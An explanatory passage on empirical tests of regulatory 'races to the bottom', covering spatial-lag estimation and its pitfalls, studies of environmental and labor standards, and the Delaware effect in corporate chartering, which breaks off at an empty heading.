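The two-state reaction function described earlier has one rival and one slope. Each of the 48 contiguous American states has 47 possible rivals, far too many for a separate slope each. Researchers therefore combine the rivals' standards into one weighted average, the spatial lag, and estimate a single slope for it:

*s*ᵢₜ = *δ* × Σ*w*ᵢⱼₜ*s*ⱼₜ + *βX*ᵢₜ + *c*ᵢ + *d*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

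Here *i* is a state, *j* is each of its rivals in turn, and *t* is a year.

- *s*ᵢₜ is the state's own standard, such as the number of inspections per factory.
- Σ*w*ᵢⱼₜ*s*ⱼₜ is the spatial lag. Each rival's standard counts according to its weight *w*, and the weights usually add up to 1.
- *δ* is the slope, as in the two-state example, but it now measures the response to the rivals' average.
- *X*ᵢₜ stands for the state's own characteristics, such as income, unemployment and the governor's party, and *β* for their effects.
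- *c*ᵢ and *d*ₜ are the constants for each state and each year.
- *e*ᵢₜ is the error, which contains everything the researcher has not measured.

The weights reflect the researcher's guess about which states compete with each other. Suppose state A has three possible rivals, B, C and D, with standards of 12, 8 and 6. If A borders only B and C, and the researcher weights neighbors equally, the rivals' average is 10. If the researcher instead weights all three by the size of their economies, at $100 billion for B, $300 billion for C and $600 billion for D, the average is 7.2. If D then cuts its standard from 6 to 4, the neighbors' average stays at 10, while the size-weighted average falls to 6. With a slope of 0.5, the neighbor weighting predicts no response from A, and the size weighting predicts that A will cut its standard by 0.6.

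Konisky acknowledges that researchers have no accepted rule for choosing a government's rivals. He used the federal Bureau of Economic Analysis's eight regions and weighted the states in each by population. Nevada's rivals are therefore California, Oregon and Washington, and California makes up most of the average. Arizona is left out, although it borders Nevada. For countries, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, weighted rivals by GDP, reasoning that both governments and investors give more attention to large economies. As a check, they also weighted countries by openness to trade.

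### Other reasons for a positive slope

The first problem with interpreting *δ* as competition is simultaneity. The rivals in the average also respond to state *i*, so a straight-line fit gives a biased estimate of state *i*'s response to them, as it did in the two-state example.

Regional shocks can also produce a slope even when states are not responding to each other. The collapse in oil prices in 1986 hurt the budgets of Texas, Oklahoma and other oil states at the same time. If each had cut inspections to save money, they would have appeared to match one another in a regression with regional weights. The year constants would remove only the part of the shock that all 48 states shared.

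Even when one government really does respond to another, it may not be competing for mobile firms. It may be learning, as when a state copies another's cheaper way of inspecting factories because it works. Voters may also compare their government with a neighboring one, which economists call yardstick competition. If they see that a neighboring state inspects its chemical plants twice as often, they may demand the same and punish a governor who refuses. Davies and Vadlamannati trace this theory to Salmon's 1987 work on taxes, and point out that workers who see better labor standards abroad may demand them at home.

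A better estimate of the slope *δ* cannot solve this last problem, because governments do respond to each other under learning and yardstick competition, which makes *δ* positive. To identify competition for firms, a researcher has to test something else it would predict, such as stronger responses in places where firms can leave easily.

### Rivals' characteristics as instruments

Researchers usually address simultaneity with instrumental variables. Konisky used the rivals' income per person, population, population density and urbanization, weighted the same way as their standards.

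The researcher first predicts the rivals' average standard from these characteristics, then estimates how a state's own standard responds to the predicted average. Suppose Ohio's rivals grow richer, and the researcher predicts from their extra income that their average standard will be four points higher. If Ohio's standard rises by two points, after allowing for changes in Ohio itself, the estimated slope is 0.5. Ohio's own rules did not make its rivals richer, so the feedback from Ohio to its rivals no longer distorts the estimate.

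This fails if the rivals' characteristics affect Ohio in some other way. Richer neighbors might buy more of what Ohio's factories make, for example, and the extra tax revenue could pay for more inspectors. Konisky cites a proof that the method still works when unmeasured influences are correlated across neighboring states, but the proof holds only if the instruments are unrelated to those influences. In the oil example they would be related, because incomes fell in Texas for the same reason that budgets shrank in Oklahoma. Controls for Oklahoma's own income and budget would help, but only to the extent that they captured the effect.

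The instruments may also be too weak. Density and urbanization change little from year to year, and the state constants already account for whatever stays the same. Konisky cites this slow change as one reason his control variables explained so little, and he drew his instruments from those same variables.

Older values of the standards can also serve as instruments. Davies and Vadlamannati first tried instruments that included values from two years earlier, which failed a test of whether they were unrelated to the error term, and then used values from three and five years earlier.

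### What the American studies found

Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) measured the strictness of each state's environmental rules by its manufacturers' pollution abatement costs. According to Konisky's summary, they found that states responded to changes in neighboring states within two years and to changes in more distant states within five. Some of the changes in abatement costs may have come from dirty plants opening or closing rather than from changes in the rules.

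Levinson (2003), in *Environmental Regulatory Competition*, confirmed the response to neighbors' abatement costs and then examined state taxes on hazardous waste disposal. A tax is a better measure of policy than abatement costs because legislators set it directly. The case is unusual, though, because many states would rather not receive the waste. If one state raises its tax, waste may move to its neighbors, which gives them a reason to raise their own taxes. The slope would be positive and waste would be crossing state borders, but the states would be pushing each other's taxes up.

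Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied what state agencies did rather than what firms paid. He used annual records of state enforcement of federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. In the companion paper, using the same data, he counted inspections per regulated facility and, separately, penalties and other actions against violators. Clean-air inspections averaged 0.145 a year per manufacturing plant, but ranged from almost none to about 0.7 across states and years. Konisky found clear evidence that states responded to their economic rivals' enforcement.

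In the companion paper, Konisky checked whether the states that responded were the ones that competition for firms should affect most. He expected stronger responses from states with small economies, slow growth, heavily polluting industry, or industry that could easily move. He split the states at their regional median on each characteristic and estimated a separate slope for each group, using two measures of enforcement for each of the three laws.

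Results by economic size were mixed. In three of the six tests, only states with smaller economies responded to their rivals, and in the other three only states with larger economies did. When states with smaller economies responded, they matched a 10% change in their rivals' enforcement with a change of 7 to 14% in the same direction. Estimates above 10% are suspicious, because if every state responded to a 10% cut with a 14% cut, the cuts would grow each round and enforcement would never settle. The margins of error are wide enough that the true response could be smaller, and shared shocks or weak instruments may also have inflated the estimates.

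The results on industry mobility were the hardest to reconcile with the race theory. States whose industry was harder to move responded significantly in five of the six tests, while states with more mobile industry did so in none. If governors were matching each other to keep factories from leaving, states with more mobile industry should have responded more. The pattern fits better with learning, yardstick competition or regional shocks, although Konisky's measure of mobility was crude. He inferred it from the fixed costs of each state's manufacturing plants, and most states score about the same on that measure.

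All these tests track one policy at a time, but a state may respond to a neighbor's policy by changing a different one of its own. For instance, a state that loses a factory to a neighbor with lax pollution rules may cut its taxes and leave its own pollution rules alone. The slope for pollution rules would then be zero even though the states were competing. *Chasing the Smokestack* (Fredriksson, List and Millimet, 2003) allows for this with a model of three policies. Using data on American states from 1977 to 1994, they found important responses across policies and concluded that studies of a single policy may understate how much governments interact.

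### Whether states follow only downward

With a positive slope, increases spread as easily as cuts. The race theory in its usual form makes the narrower prediction that a state stricter than its rivals will follow their cuts, because it otherwise risks losing firms. A state that is already laxer has the advantage, so competition gives it no reason to raise its standards when stricter rivals raise theirs.

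Researchers test this by estimating how much a state changes its standard when its rivals change theirs. They estimate one slope, *δ*₁, for years when the state is stricter than its rivals and another, *δ*₂, for years when it is laxer. A race to the bottom requires a positive *δ*₁ and a *δ*₂ that is smaller or zero. For example, if *δ*₁ is 0.5 and *δ*₂ is 0, a state with a standard of 10 would cut it to 9 when its rivals cut their average from 8 to 6, but would keep it at 10 when they raised their average from 14 to 16. In a race to the top, *δ*₂ would be the larger slope.

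The American studies gave three different answers. Fredriksson and Millimet split a state's rivals by how strict they were at the start. States responded to changes in the stricter rivals but not in the laxer ones, which looks more like a race to the top.

Woods (2006) found the opposite in state enforcement of federal surface-mining rules. As Konisky describes the study, states adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors' average, but not when it was laxer. Chance could explain some of the adjustment by stricter states, since a state that inspects unusually often one year will probably inspect less the next. But an unusually lax state should likewise tend to inspect more the next year, and Woods did not find that.

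Konisky found that states followed their rivals both when this would help them attract investment and when it would make that harder, so the evidence was about as strong for a race to the top as for a race to the bottom. His doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, reports that competition led some states to weaken enforcement and others to strengthen it.

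Woods and Konisky probably disagree partly because they studied different industries. Surface mines produce mainly coal, and mines in different states sell much the same product to the same power plants, so a cost advantage in one state can quickly take sales from another. Officials in a mining state also know which companies they might lose. The three laws Konisky studied cover thousands of facilities in very different industries, many of which don't compete with one another. The methods also differed. Woods modeled the gap between a state and its competitors, while Konisky estimated a spatial lag with instrumental variables. None of the studies compared here applied both methods to both sets of records, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

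The test is also limited for all three results because competition for firms can produce equal slopes on both sides. When its rivals become stricter, a lax state can tighten a little and still keep its advantage, so it may well follow them upward. So although Woods's pattern is good evidence for a race in mining enforcement, Konisky's two-sided pattern does not show that competition was harmless.

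### What happened when Washington stepped back

A change in federal policy offers a test that does not depend on a slope. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, passed some environmental authority to the states, mainly through administrative reforms and cuts in federal grants. If federal control had been holding back a race to the bottom, state standards should then have begun to fall.

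List and Gerking (2000) looked for a race to the bottom in state data on pollution and abatement spending from the Reagan years. Holzinger and Sommerer cite their paper as one of several that found no such race in the United States and found improvements in several measures of environmental quality. Millimet (2003) used similar data from the same period and also found no race to the bottom. Levinson tested whether states became more responsive to one another in the 1980s, as greater state control should have made them. Konisky reports that Levinson found no convincing evidence of this for either abatement costs or hazardous-waste taxes.

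The main objection is that the Reagan reforms left federal minimum standards in place. Under the main pollution laws, a state that wants to run its own program must adopt rules at least as strict as the federal ones, and if it doesn't, the EPA runs the program. States could drop rules that went beyond the federal minimum or enforce the minimum less vigorously, but they could not openly undercut it. The findings therefore show that a partial transfer of power did not set off a visible fall, but we can infer little from them about what states would do with no federal minimum.

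States still had considerable room to fall below that floor by enforcing it weakly. State agencies carried out 96% of inspections and 88% of punitive actions under the Clean Water Act in 2003, according to Konisky. States could have raced to weaken enforcement without changing any written rules, and emissions data would show this only if weaker enforcement led plants to pollute more.

The change also reached every state at once, so researchers had no unaffected states for comparison. The deep recession of the early 1980s and the closure of many old steel mills would have cleaned the air whatever the states did. Federal pressure also didn't simply disappear. Wood's *Principals, bureaucrats, and responsiveness in Clean Air enforcements* tracked clean-air monitoring and enforcement month by month from 1977 to 1985. Reagan's appointments and budget cuts reduced both for a while, but the EPA pushed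 back hard. A fall in standards would have been just as hard to interpret, because states that lost federal grants could afford fewer inspectors even if they ignored their rivals.

A fall would not by itself have shown harm. In *Environmental Federalism*, Millimet (2013) notes that researchers generally don't know the efficient level of protection, so studies of devolution tend to report environmental quality instead. He adds that central control may also be inefficient. A fair test of link 5 would therefore have to compare two imperfect systems.

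Competition can also turn the federal minimum into a maximum. Many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which stop their environmental agencies from regulating emissions more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) compared when states adopted these laws and how much they covered, and found that economic competition between states drove the laws' spread. These laws prevent later increases in standards even when they don't lower existing ones, which makes them an unusually explicit form of regulatory chill.

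### European rules

Holzinger and Sommerer's data on mostly European countries record the rules themselves, which avoids one weakness of the Reagan studies. Overall, countries tightened rules far more often than they loosened them, but that count includes rules that competition wouldn't be expected to affect.

The best place to look for a race to the bottom is among rules that raise production costs in internationally traded industries and have no common minimum standard. In Holzinger and Sommerer's data, limits on what factories discharge into water fit that description because the European Union had not harmonized them. Governments loosened these limits in 23 of 133 changes, or 17%. Excluding changes that reflected only a new car-exhaust test, the discharge limits account for 23 of the 37 cuts.

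The cuts were concentrated where the race theory predicts them. Holzinger and Sommerer attribute them largely to Mexico and the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe. Most of the Eastern European governments had adopted extremely strict limits for the sake of their reputation but had not enforced them, and in the 1990s they replaced these with limits they could apply. If that is right, the rules became weaker on paper and perhaps stricter in practice. The explanation is plausible, but the same governments were also trying to attract Western investors, and the counts alone can't separate the two motives.

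To explain the increases, Holzinger and Sommerer tested whether countries more exposed to competition tightened their rules more or less often. Dependence on trade made no detectable difference. European Union members tightened their rules about 39% more often than otherwise similar countries, although this relationship was not statistically significant for rules on production processes alone.

The result on trade is also a rough test of chill, since fear of foreign competition should make trade-dependent countries tighten less often. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether they do. For a difference in trade equal to a country's whole GDP, the data are compatible with tightening anywhere from about 43% less often to 40% more often. Holzinger and Sommerer also did not estimate a spatial lag in this study, so they did not measure how one government responded to another.

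Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that governments and companies avoided a race to the bottom by agreeing on common European standards, which they call a "race to Brussels". A common standard works like a cartel, because no member can gain by undercutting the others. For example, the European Community limited sulfur dioxide from large power plants and similar installations in 1988. The number of countries in the sample with their own limits had already risen from nine in 1983 to 14 in 1987, and those countries had a reason to bind the rest. But sulfur dioxide also drifts across borders, and that alone could justify a common rule. Holzinger and Sommerer concede that they cannot tell from their data which motive mattered. If fear of competition did lead governments to harmonize, it partly explains why there were so few cuts, and countries without a body like the European Union might behave differently.

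### Chinese provinces

Chinese provinces are a harder case for the optimistic view, because the central government judges provincial officials partly on economic growth, and those officials have wide influence over how strictly factories must comply with environmental rules. In *Greening China*, Zeng and Eastin (2011) combined provincial pollution data with a survey of business executives and a case study of a paper company. They concluded that provinces did not lower their environmental standards to attract foreign investment, and that provinces more involved in world trade tended to have better environmental conditions.

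Zeng and Eastin argue that foreign buyers may avoid goods from a province known for dirty production, or foreign governments may inspect them more closely. Chinese exporters already had low costs, so weaker pollution rules would have added little to their advantage. Foreign companies may also bring cleaner equipment and the standards they follow at home. These effects depend on where the companies and customers come from. Zeng and Eastin found better environmental performance in provinces that exported mainly to countries with strict rules or received most of their investment from them. Their case study shows that a company from a weakly regulated country can bring poor practices with it.

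That fits the earlier evidence that weak provincial rules attracted polluting investment mainly through Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. An official may therefore gain a few factories by relaxing enforcement, but has a reason not to relax it if he or she wants to sell to Europe or the United States.

The evidence is weaker on whether provinces respond to each other. Pollution can fall even while officials relax enforcement, because factories install modern equipment. Trade and clean production may also share a cause, since richer coastal provinces attract more foreign business and have residents who demand cleaner air. Zeng and Eastin's results count against the claim that openness to trade drives Chinese provinces into a general race to the bottom, but a province could still relax enforcement in a particular industry because a neighbor did, without changing the overall pattern.

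## Labor standards: why similar data gave opposite answers

Data on labor rights allow a much wider test of link 4 than data on pollution rules, because researchers have scored well over a hundred countries on how they treat unions, year by year since 1985. Two studies used such scores to test whether governments match each other's cuts. Davies and Vadlamannati found that they do, but *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi 2022) found no sign of it, even though some of its scores came from the same source. Both studies cover collective rights, such as the right to form a union or bargain with an employer, not wages, hours or workplace safety.

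### The study that found matching

The 2011 draft by Davies and Vadlamannati covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. Its index, which the political scientist Layna Mosley developed, combines a score for a country's labor laws with a score for its practices, meaning how far governments and employers respect workers' rights. Both scores fell over the period, and the practices score fell faster.

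In the main estimate, which weights rivals by GDP, a country lowers its score by 0.41 points if all the others lower theirs by one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.61. The model controls for income, growth, openness to trade, democracy, the government's ideology and ratification of two conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). It also includes the country's own score from the previous year, because labor rights change slowly.

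The slope is 0.37 for practices alone. For laws it is 0.13, which is not statistically different from zero. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments keep good laws for appearances and compete by not enforcing them. Consistent with this, they found that countries with the ILO conventions had better laws but worse practices. But the contrast between laws and practices depends on how rivals are weighted. When they weighted rivals by income per person or by openness to trade, the slopes for laws were 0.93 and 0.69, both significant.

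Matching was concentrated in countries with weak rights. The slope was 0.45 for countries below the median score and an insignificant 0.06 for those above it. By region, the slope was positive in Latin America and, for practices only, in the Middle East and North Africa. It was negative in Asia, but lost significance on every measure when China and India were both excluded. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years. It also finds more matching in practices than in laws, and the strongest matching among developing countries with weak standards. All the coefficients here are from the draft.

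A positive slope can mean that countries match each other's increases as well as cuts, so in the draft Davies and Vadlamannati infer a race to the bottom from the slope together with the falling scores. A common shock would also produce a positive slope and falling scores. They reply that rights declined at a similar pace in the weak and strong groups, yet only the weak group showed much matching. This is a good answer to the concern about a trend shared by all countries, but it doesn't address shocks that mainly hit countries with weak rights.

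The size of the main estimate is also a problem. It implies that a country's score moves by about 0.75 of any change in its own score the year before, plus 0.41 of any change in its rivals' current average. Suppose every country's score is one point lower this year for some shared reason. Next year's fall, *y*, is then given by *y* = 0.75 + 0.41*y*, so it is about 1.27 points. At that rate, a one-point fall in 1985 would have grown to more than 50 points by 2002, but no country in the sample ever scored above 37. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a stable process, and the estimates for practices are just about stable. But we would expect an estimate this large if the slope also reflected a decline with other causes.

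### The study that found none

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked only at practices. They used two panels, one with Mosley's data and one with the newer WorkR dataset, which grades countries from 0 to 4. They also studied competition for export markets rather than for investment, so both studies could be right.

| | Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011 draft | Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi |
|---|---|---|
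| Countries and years | 148, 1985–2002 | 137, 1985–2002; 144, 1994–2010 |
| Competition for | Investment | Exports |
| A rival's weight depends on | Its GDP | Similarity of its exports and their volume |
| Rivals' scores from | The same year | The year before |
| Instruments | Rivals' characteristics and older scores | Rivals' democracy and government ideology |
| Allowance for time | A straight-line trend | A constant for each five-year period |

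The studies share many controls, but Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi add population, foreign investment, World Trade Organization membership and the number of international pro-labor groups active in the country. They argue that earlier researchers found races because of five study design choices.

**Directionality** is about which way the rivals moved. Earlier studies of labor rights pooled years when rivals' standards improved with years when they worsened, so a country that followed its rivals up from 10 to 12 counted toward the slope as much as one that followed them down. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi therefore kept only the observations in which rivals' standards had, on balance, worsened since the previous year. This fits the theory but leaves less data. The first panel could have supplied up to 2,329 yearly changes, and the main estimate uses 884 observations.

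**Specificity** is how narrowly a study defines competing products. Wang (2018), in *Economic Competition, Policy Interdependence, and Labour Rights*, gave more weight to countries with similar exports, but sorted those exports into only ten categories. One category contains both wood products and steel, so a country selling plywood could count as a close rival of one selling steel beams. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used the next, finer level of the same classification, which separates the two. Even finer categories would describe competition better, but many poor countries' trade records have gaps at that level.

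**Proportionality** means counting how much a rival exports as well as what it exports. The similarity between Cambodia's and China's exports is the same in both directions, but Cambodian exporters have far more reason to worry about a change in China than Chinese exporters have to worry about one in Cambodia. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi multiplied the similarity of two countries' exports by the rival's share of world exports in the products both sell. If two rivals' exports are equally similar to Cambodia's, and one rival has 20% of those world exports and the other 1%, the first counts 20 times as much. Weighting by GDP can mislead too, because it gives a large economy a heavy weight even if it sells nothing similar, though this matters less in a study of investment.

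**Exposure heterogeneity** means that some countries face more competition than others. Researchers usually scale the weights given to each country's rivals so that they add up to 1. If a country has only one rival, that rival gets a weight of 1 whether the correlation between their exports is 0.1 or 0.9. The scaling also treats North Korea as being as exposed to competition as South Korea. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead divided all the weights by one common number, which preserves the differences in exposure.

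**Endogeneity** is the feedback problem from the previous section, in which a country also influences its rivals. If a right-wing government takes office in a rival country and weakens the unions there, labor practices elsewhere probably had little to do with the change. The instruments isolate changes of this kind. They predicted rivals' practices well and passed the usual test of whether they give similar estimates. The results could still be biased if a shared cause makes several competing countries more or less democratic at once, although controlling for a country's own level of democracy removes part of that influence.

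### What the null result rules out

None of the four main estimates is statistically significant. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Panel and model | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mosley's data, with the country's previous score | 0.004 | −0.045 to 0.053 |
| Mosley's data, without it | 0.001 | −0.050 to 0.052 |
| WorkR, with the country's previous score | −0.025 | −0.143 to 0.093 |
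| WorkR, without it | −0.049 | −0.233 to 0.135 |

The earlier slope of 0.41 and the later one of 0.004 are on different scales, so they don't show that the effect shrank a hundredfold. Davies and Vadlamannati's weights add up to 1, so their slope is a country's response to a one-point cut by every rival. In the later study, the weights add up to a different total for each country, and the response is the slope multiplied by that total. With a slope of 0.05, a country facing a one-point cut by all its rivals would cut by 0.025 if its weights totaled 0.5, and by 0.4 if they totaled 8.

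The intervals therefore rule out slopes above roughly 0.05 in the first panel and 0.09 to 0.14 in the second, but only on the later study's own scale, and they do not by themselves rule out the earlier estimate. The WorkR result is also more compatible with a slow race than it first appears. Countries in that panel carry over about 73% of a change from one year to the next, so a permanent cut by a country's rivals would eventually have almost four times its first-year effect. At the top of the interval, the slope would grow from 0.09 to about 0.34.

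Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also tested for regulatory chill. If fear of rivals stops a government from improving labor practices, then improvements among those rivals should free it to improve its own. They found no evidence of this. The test can detect chill even if labor practices never get worse, but only if rivals sometimes improve. If competition held back every country at once, there would be few improvements to respond to. A government might also hold back because it doubts that its rivals' improvements will last.

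One of their many alternative models did give some evidence of a race. It used WorkR and the ten broad export categories, and its slope was positive but significant only at the 10% level. It also left out the country's previous score and did not correct for errors that persist from year to year. With so many models, one result at that significance level could easily be due to chance.

### Which choice changed the answer

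Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also reversed their choices one at a time. They included the years in which rivals improved, ignored export volumes, scaled each country's weights to sum to 1 and dropped the instruments. None of these changes produced evidence of a race. Scaling the weights even produced a significant negative slope in Mosley's data, the opposite of what a race would produce. So although the five choices are sensible, none alone explains why the earlier studies found matching.

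Wang's study is the closest comparison, since his data run from 1994 to 2009 and he reports similar results from both datasets. He examined competition for investment, for exports and against imports, and found that countries matched their competitors' practices but mostly not their laws. He left out country constants because they would have biased his type of model. Without them, lasting similarities between competitors, such as decades of weak unions in two clothing exporters, can look like matching.

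Yet Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no effect even in a simple regression without country constants. The weights are therefore a more likely source of the disagreement, especially since their one weakly positive result came when they used the same broad export categories as Wang.

The weights probably matter in Davies and Vadlamannati's draft too. Suppose China has 15% of the sample's GDP, and Kenya and Bolivia have less than 1% each. Apart from Kenya and Bolivia, the averages for the two countries' rivals contain the same countries in nearly the same proportions. So in any one year, almost every small country has the same spatial lag. The draft has 2,334 observations, but the lag varies mainly from year to year, and there are only 18 years, so its changes are hard to separate from other changes in the world over that period.

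Adding the spatial lag reverses the model's estimated trend in labor rights. Without the lag, labor rights fall by 0.29 points a year, after allowing for each country's previous score. With the lag weighted by GDP, they rise by 0.10 points a year. In the model with the lag, matching between countries therefore accounts for all of the worldwide decline and a little more.

### A slope that comes from arithmetic

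Researchers usually add year constants to control for shocks that affect every country. When Davies and Vadlamannati tried them in the draft, the slopes became −5.8 for the combined index, −8.2 for practices and −4.9 for laws. Taken literally, the first slope means that a country would raise its combined score by almost six points if all its rivals cut theirs by one. No government behaves like that, and the result comes from how researchers construct the spatial lag.

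Take *N* countries with equal weights. A country's own score is *s*, and the average of all *N* scores that year is *m*. The scores add up to *Nm*, so the average of the country's rivals is

*L* = (*Nm* − *s*) / (*N* − 1)

Year constants remove the year's average from every variable. The average of *L* over all countries is also *m*, and subtracting it gives

*L* − *m* = −(*s* − *m*) / (*N* − 1)

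or, turned round,

*s* − *m* = −(*N* − 1) × (*L* − *m*)

The slope is −(*N* − 1). A country that scores above the average must have rivals who score below it on average, because their average leaves out its own high score. With five countries, the slope is −4:

| Country | Own score | Rivals' average | Own score minus year's average | Rivals' average minus year's average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
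| A | 10 | 5.0 | 4 | −1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| C | 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| D | 4 | 6.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| E | 2 | 7.0 | −4 | 1.0 |

If A cuts its score by two points and the other four match it exactly, the scores become 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the last two columns stay the same. If the countries instead ignore one another and their scores change at random, the columns change but the slope is still −4. Instrumental variables do not help, because the relationship is exact and any instrument will give the same slope. Adding countries makes the problem worse, and with 148 of them the slope would be −147.

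GDP weights loosen the arithmetic without removing it. If a country has a share *w* of the sample's GDP and *G* is the GDP-weighted average of all the scores, then

*L* − *G* = −[*w* / (1 − *w*)] × (*s* − *G*)

The formula gives a slope of −9 for a country with a tenth of total GDP and −5 for one with a sixth. Small countries have almost identical spatial lags, so the largest economies supply most of the variation left after including the year constants. The draft's slopes of −4.9 to −8.2 match the formula's results for economies with about 11 to 17% of total GDP. The formula therefore explains the slopes' sign and rough size even if no government reacts to another. The full model also has controls and instruments, so this does not prove that the slopes are pure arithmetic.

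Davies and Vadlamannati were therefore right to reject those estimates. But the straight-line trend they used instead removes only steady change, so sudden shocks common to many countries could still bias their results. The collapse of communism, for example, altered labor rights in many countries within a few years. Similarly, if human-rights reports became more thorough everywhere, they would record more violations, and practice scores would fall together even if nothing had changed for workers. That could explain why the draft found more matching in practices than in laws.

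Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's five-year constants are a compromise that reduces both problems without eliminating them. Shocks within a five-year period can still raise the slope, and the arithmetic can still lower it.

### Rules on hiring and firing

Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, tested whether firms respond to looser labor rules and whether governments copy each other. He studied employment protection (the rules on dismissing workers and hiring temporary ones) from 1985 to 2007 in 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Average strictness in the OECD fell over the period from 2.45 to 2.04 on a scale from 0 to 6.

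One of his examples is the American company Hoover, which moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon, France, to Cambuslang, Scotland, in 1993. Britain was advertising its flexible rules at the time, and a Hoover executive said that France's higher non-wage labor costs were one reason for the move.

To see whether this was typical, Olney measured the sales of American companies' foreign affiliates. Rules that were 1% looser went with total sales that were about 0.2% higher. The increase was 0.8% for output shipped back to the United States, which could be made almost anywhere, but only 0.19% for sales to local customers, which require the affiliate to be nearby. Labor-intensive industries also responded more than others. We would expect this pattern if firms were moving to avoid the rules, so Olney's evidence for link 2 is fairly strong, at least for American investors in these countries.

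His evidence that governments match each other is weaker. He used three sets of weights, and his main estimates include constants for each decade. Each slope below is the percentage change in a country's strictness associated with a 1% change in its rivals' strictness the year before.

| Weights in Olney | Decade constants | Five-year constants | Year constants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All rivals equal | 1.84 | 1.08 | −15.13 |
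| Nearer rivals count more | 1.12 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Rivals with more mobile US investment count more | 1.06 | 0.47 | −7.59 |

The year-constant estimates again show the effect of the arithmetic. With 26 countries and equal weights, the exact slope would be −25. Olney's estimates are closer to zero because he used logarithms and the previous year's scores, and because some countries lack data for some years. He explains the problem and prefers constants that cover longer periods. But all three decade-constant slopes are above 1, which would mean each round of cuts was larger than the last. They shrink by 38 to 55% with five-year constants, as they would if countries had been loosening their rules together for other reasons. The arithmetic may also explain part of the drop.

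Distance weights give countries more distinct sets of rivals, since Australia and France have different neighbors. The arithmetic then pulls the year-constant slope down less, and the slope is close to zero and not significant. This is the most useful of the three year-constant estimates, and it does not support matching, although the arithmetic still pulls it down somewhat.

Olney addresses the worry about shared trends with instrumental variables, predicting each rival's rules from the ideology and strength of its ruling party and from its rate of union membership. He argues that if shared trends had inflated the original slopes, the instruments should have made them smaller. Two of the three slopes rose, to 1.71 when nearer rivals count more and to 2.86 with the investment weights, but the third fell to 1.61 when all rivals count equally. However, union membership was declining in many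 rich countries during the same decades, so the predicted rules could share a trend too. Olney also did not test whether governments that depend more on mobile investment respond more to their rivals, which would have helped to separate competition for firms from a general change in ideas about labor markets.

### Whether the resulting standards are too low

Even clear evidence of matching would not settle link 5. Im and McLaren model countries that produce goods together through international supply chains in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*. In their model, each government sets stricter labor standards than it would without trade, because trade makes people richer and they want better conditions. When more countries join the world economy, standards fall in a country whose competitors closely resemble it and rise in one whose competitors are different.

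The fall need not be harmful in Im and McLaren's model, where standards start out stricter than optimal because a country can pass some of their cost on to others, such as foreign consumers who pay more for the goods. A small cut under competitive pressure could then be an improvement. This result comes from a simplified theory, not data. Olney leaves open whether looser employment protection is harmful. It may make one worker's job less secure and make it easier for another to be hired.

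## The Delaware effect: what happens when firms choose their regulator

Studies of pollution and labor rules had no direct measure of who gained or lost when a standard fell, but studies of corporate law can use share prices to measure the effect on shareholders. Much of corporate law governs what directors, managers and large shareholders owe to a company's other owners, and if those owners expect a change in the law to leave them worse off, the share price should drop.

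An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices and factories are, and that state's law governs its internal affairs, such as directors' duties and shareholders' votes. As Kahan (2023) explains in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, a company usually changes states by merging into a subsidiary it owns in the new state. The board must propose the merger, and holders of a majority of the shares must approve it.

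States earn fees from the companies that incorporate there. *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2002) reported that half of the country's public companies were incorporated in Delaware, which has less than a third of one percent of the American population. The state collected about $600 million in franchise taxes in 2001, or $3,000 for every household of four. By 2025, corporate taxes and fees brought in more than $2 billion a year, nearly a third of the state's revenue (Spotlight Delaware, 2025).

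### Cary and Winter

In 1974 Cary argued that Delaware's income from incorporations gives it a reason to please the managers who decide where to incorporate, even at shareholders' expense, and that other states then loosen their own laws to keep up. The Delaware effect is this downward pull on standards when firms can choose the jurisdiction that regulates them. It is the opposite of the California effect, in which firms can't avoid a strict rule without giving up a large market.

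Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated in a state that lets managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. Managers who need to raise money should therefore choose a state that protects shareholders.

Which argument applies depends on when the company chooses its law. Suppose a founder who owns all of a company chooses the law before selling 60% of the shares to the public. Under a strict law, the company is worth $100 million, so she receives $60 million and keeps shares worth $40 million, for a total of $100 million. A lax law would let her later take $10 million for herself, in ways that cost the company $15 million. Investors would therefore value the company at $85 million. She would receive $51 million, keep shares worth $34 million and later take $10 million, for a total of $95 million. She does better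 under the strict law, as Winter predicted.

Once she has sold the shares, she now has an incentive to move the firm to the lax state. Her remaining 40% is worth $40 million under the strict law. After a move, she would have $34 million in shares plus the $10 million, a gain of $4 million, and the other shareholders would lose $9 million.

The other shareholders can block such a move if they have enough shares. Kahan doubts that large investors such as pension funds regularly approve moves that reduce a company's value. But shareholders can't start a move themselves, so a board that likes a lax state can keep the company there.

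Much of the research on this dispute looked for a Delaware premium, a higher market value for firms incorporated in Delaware. The premium is a difference between firms under different states' laws at the same time, while the Delaware effect is the way competition changes the laws of all the states. The two are easy to confuse because some papers call the premium the "Delaware effect".

### Share prices when companies move

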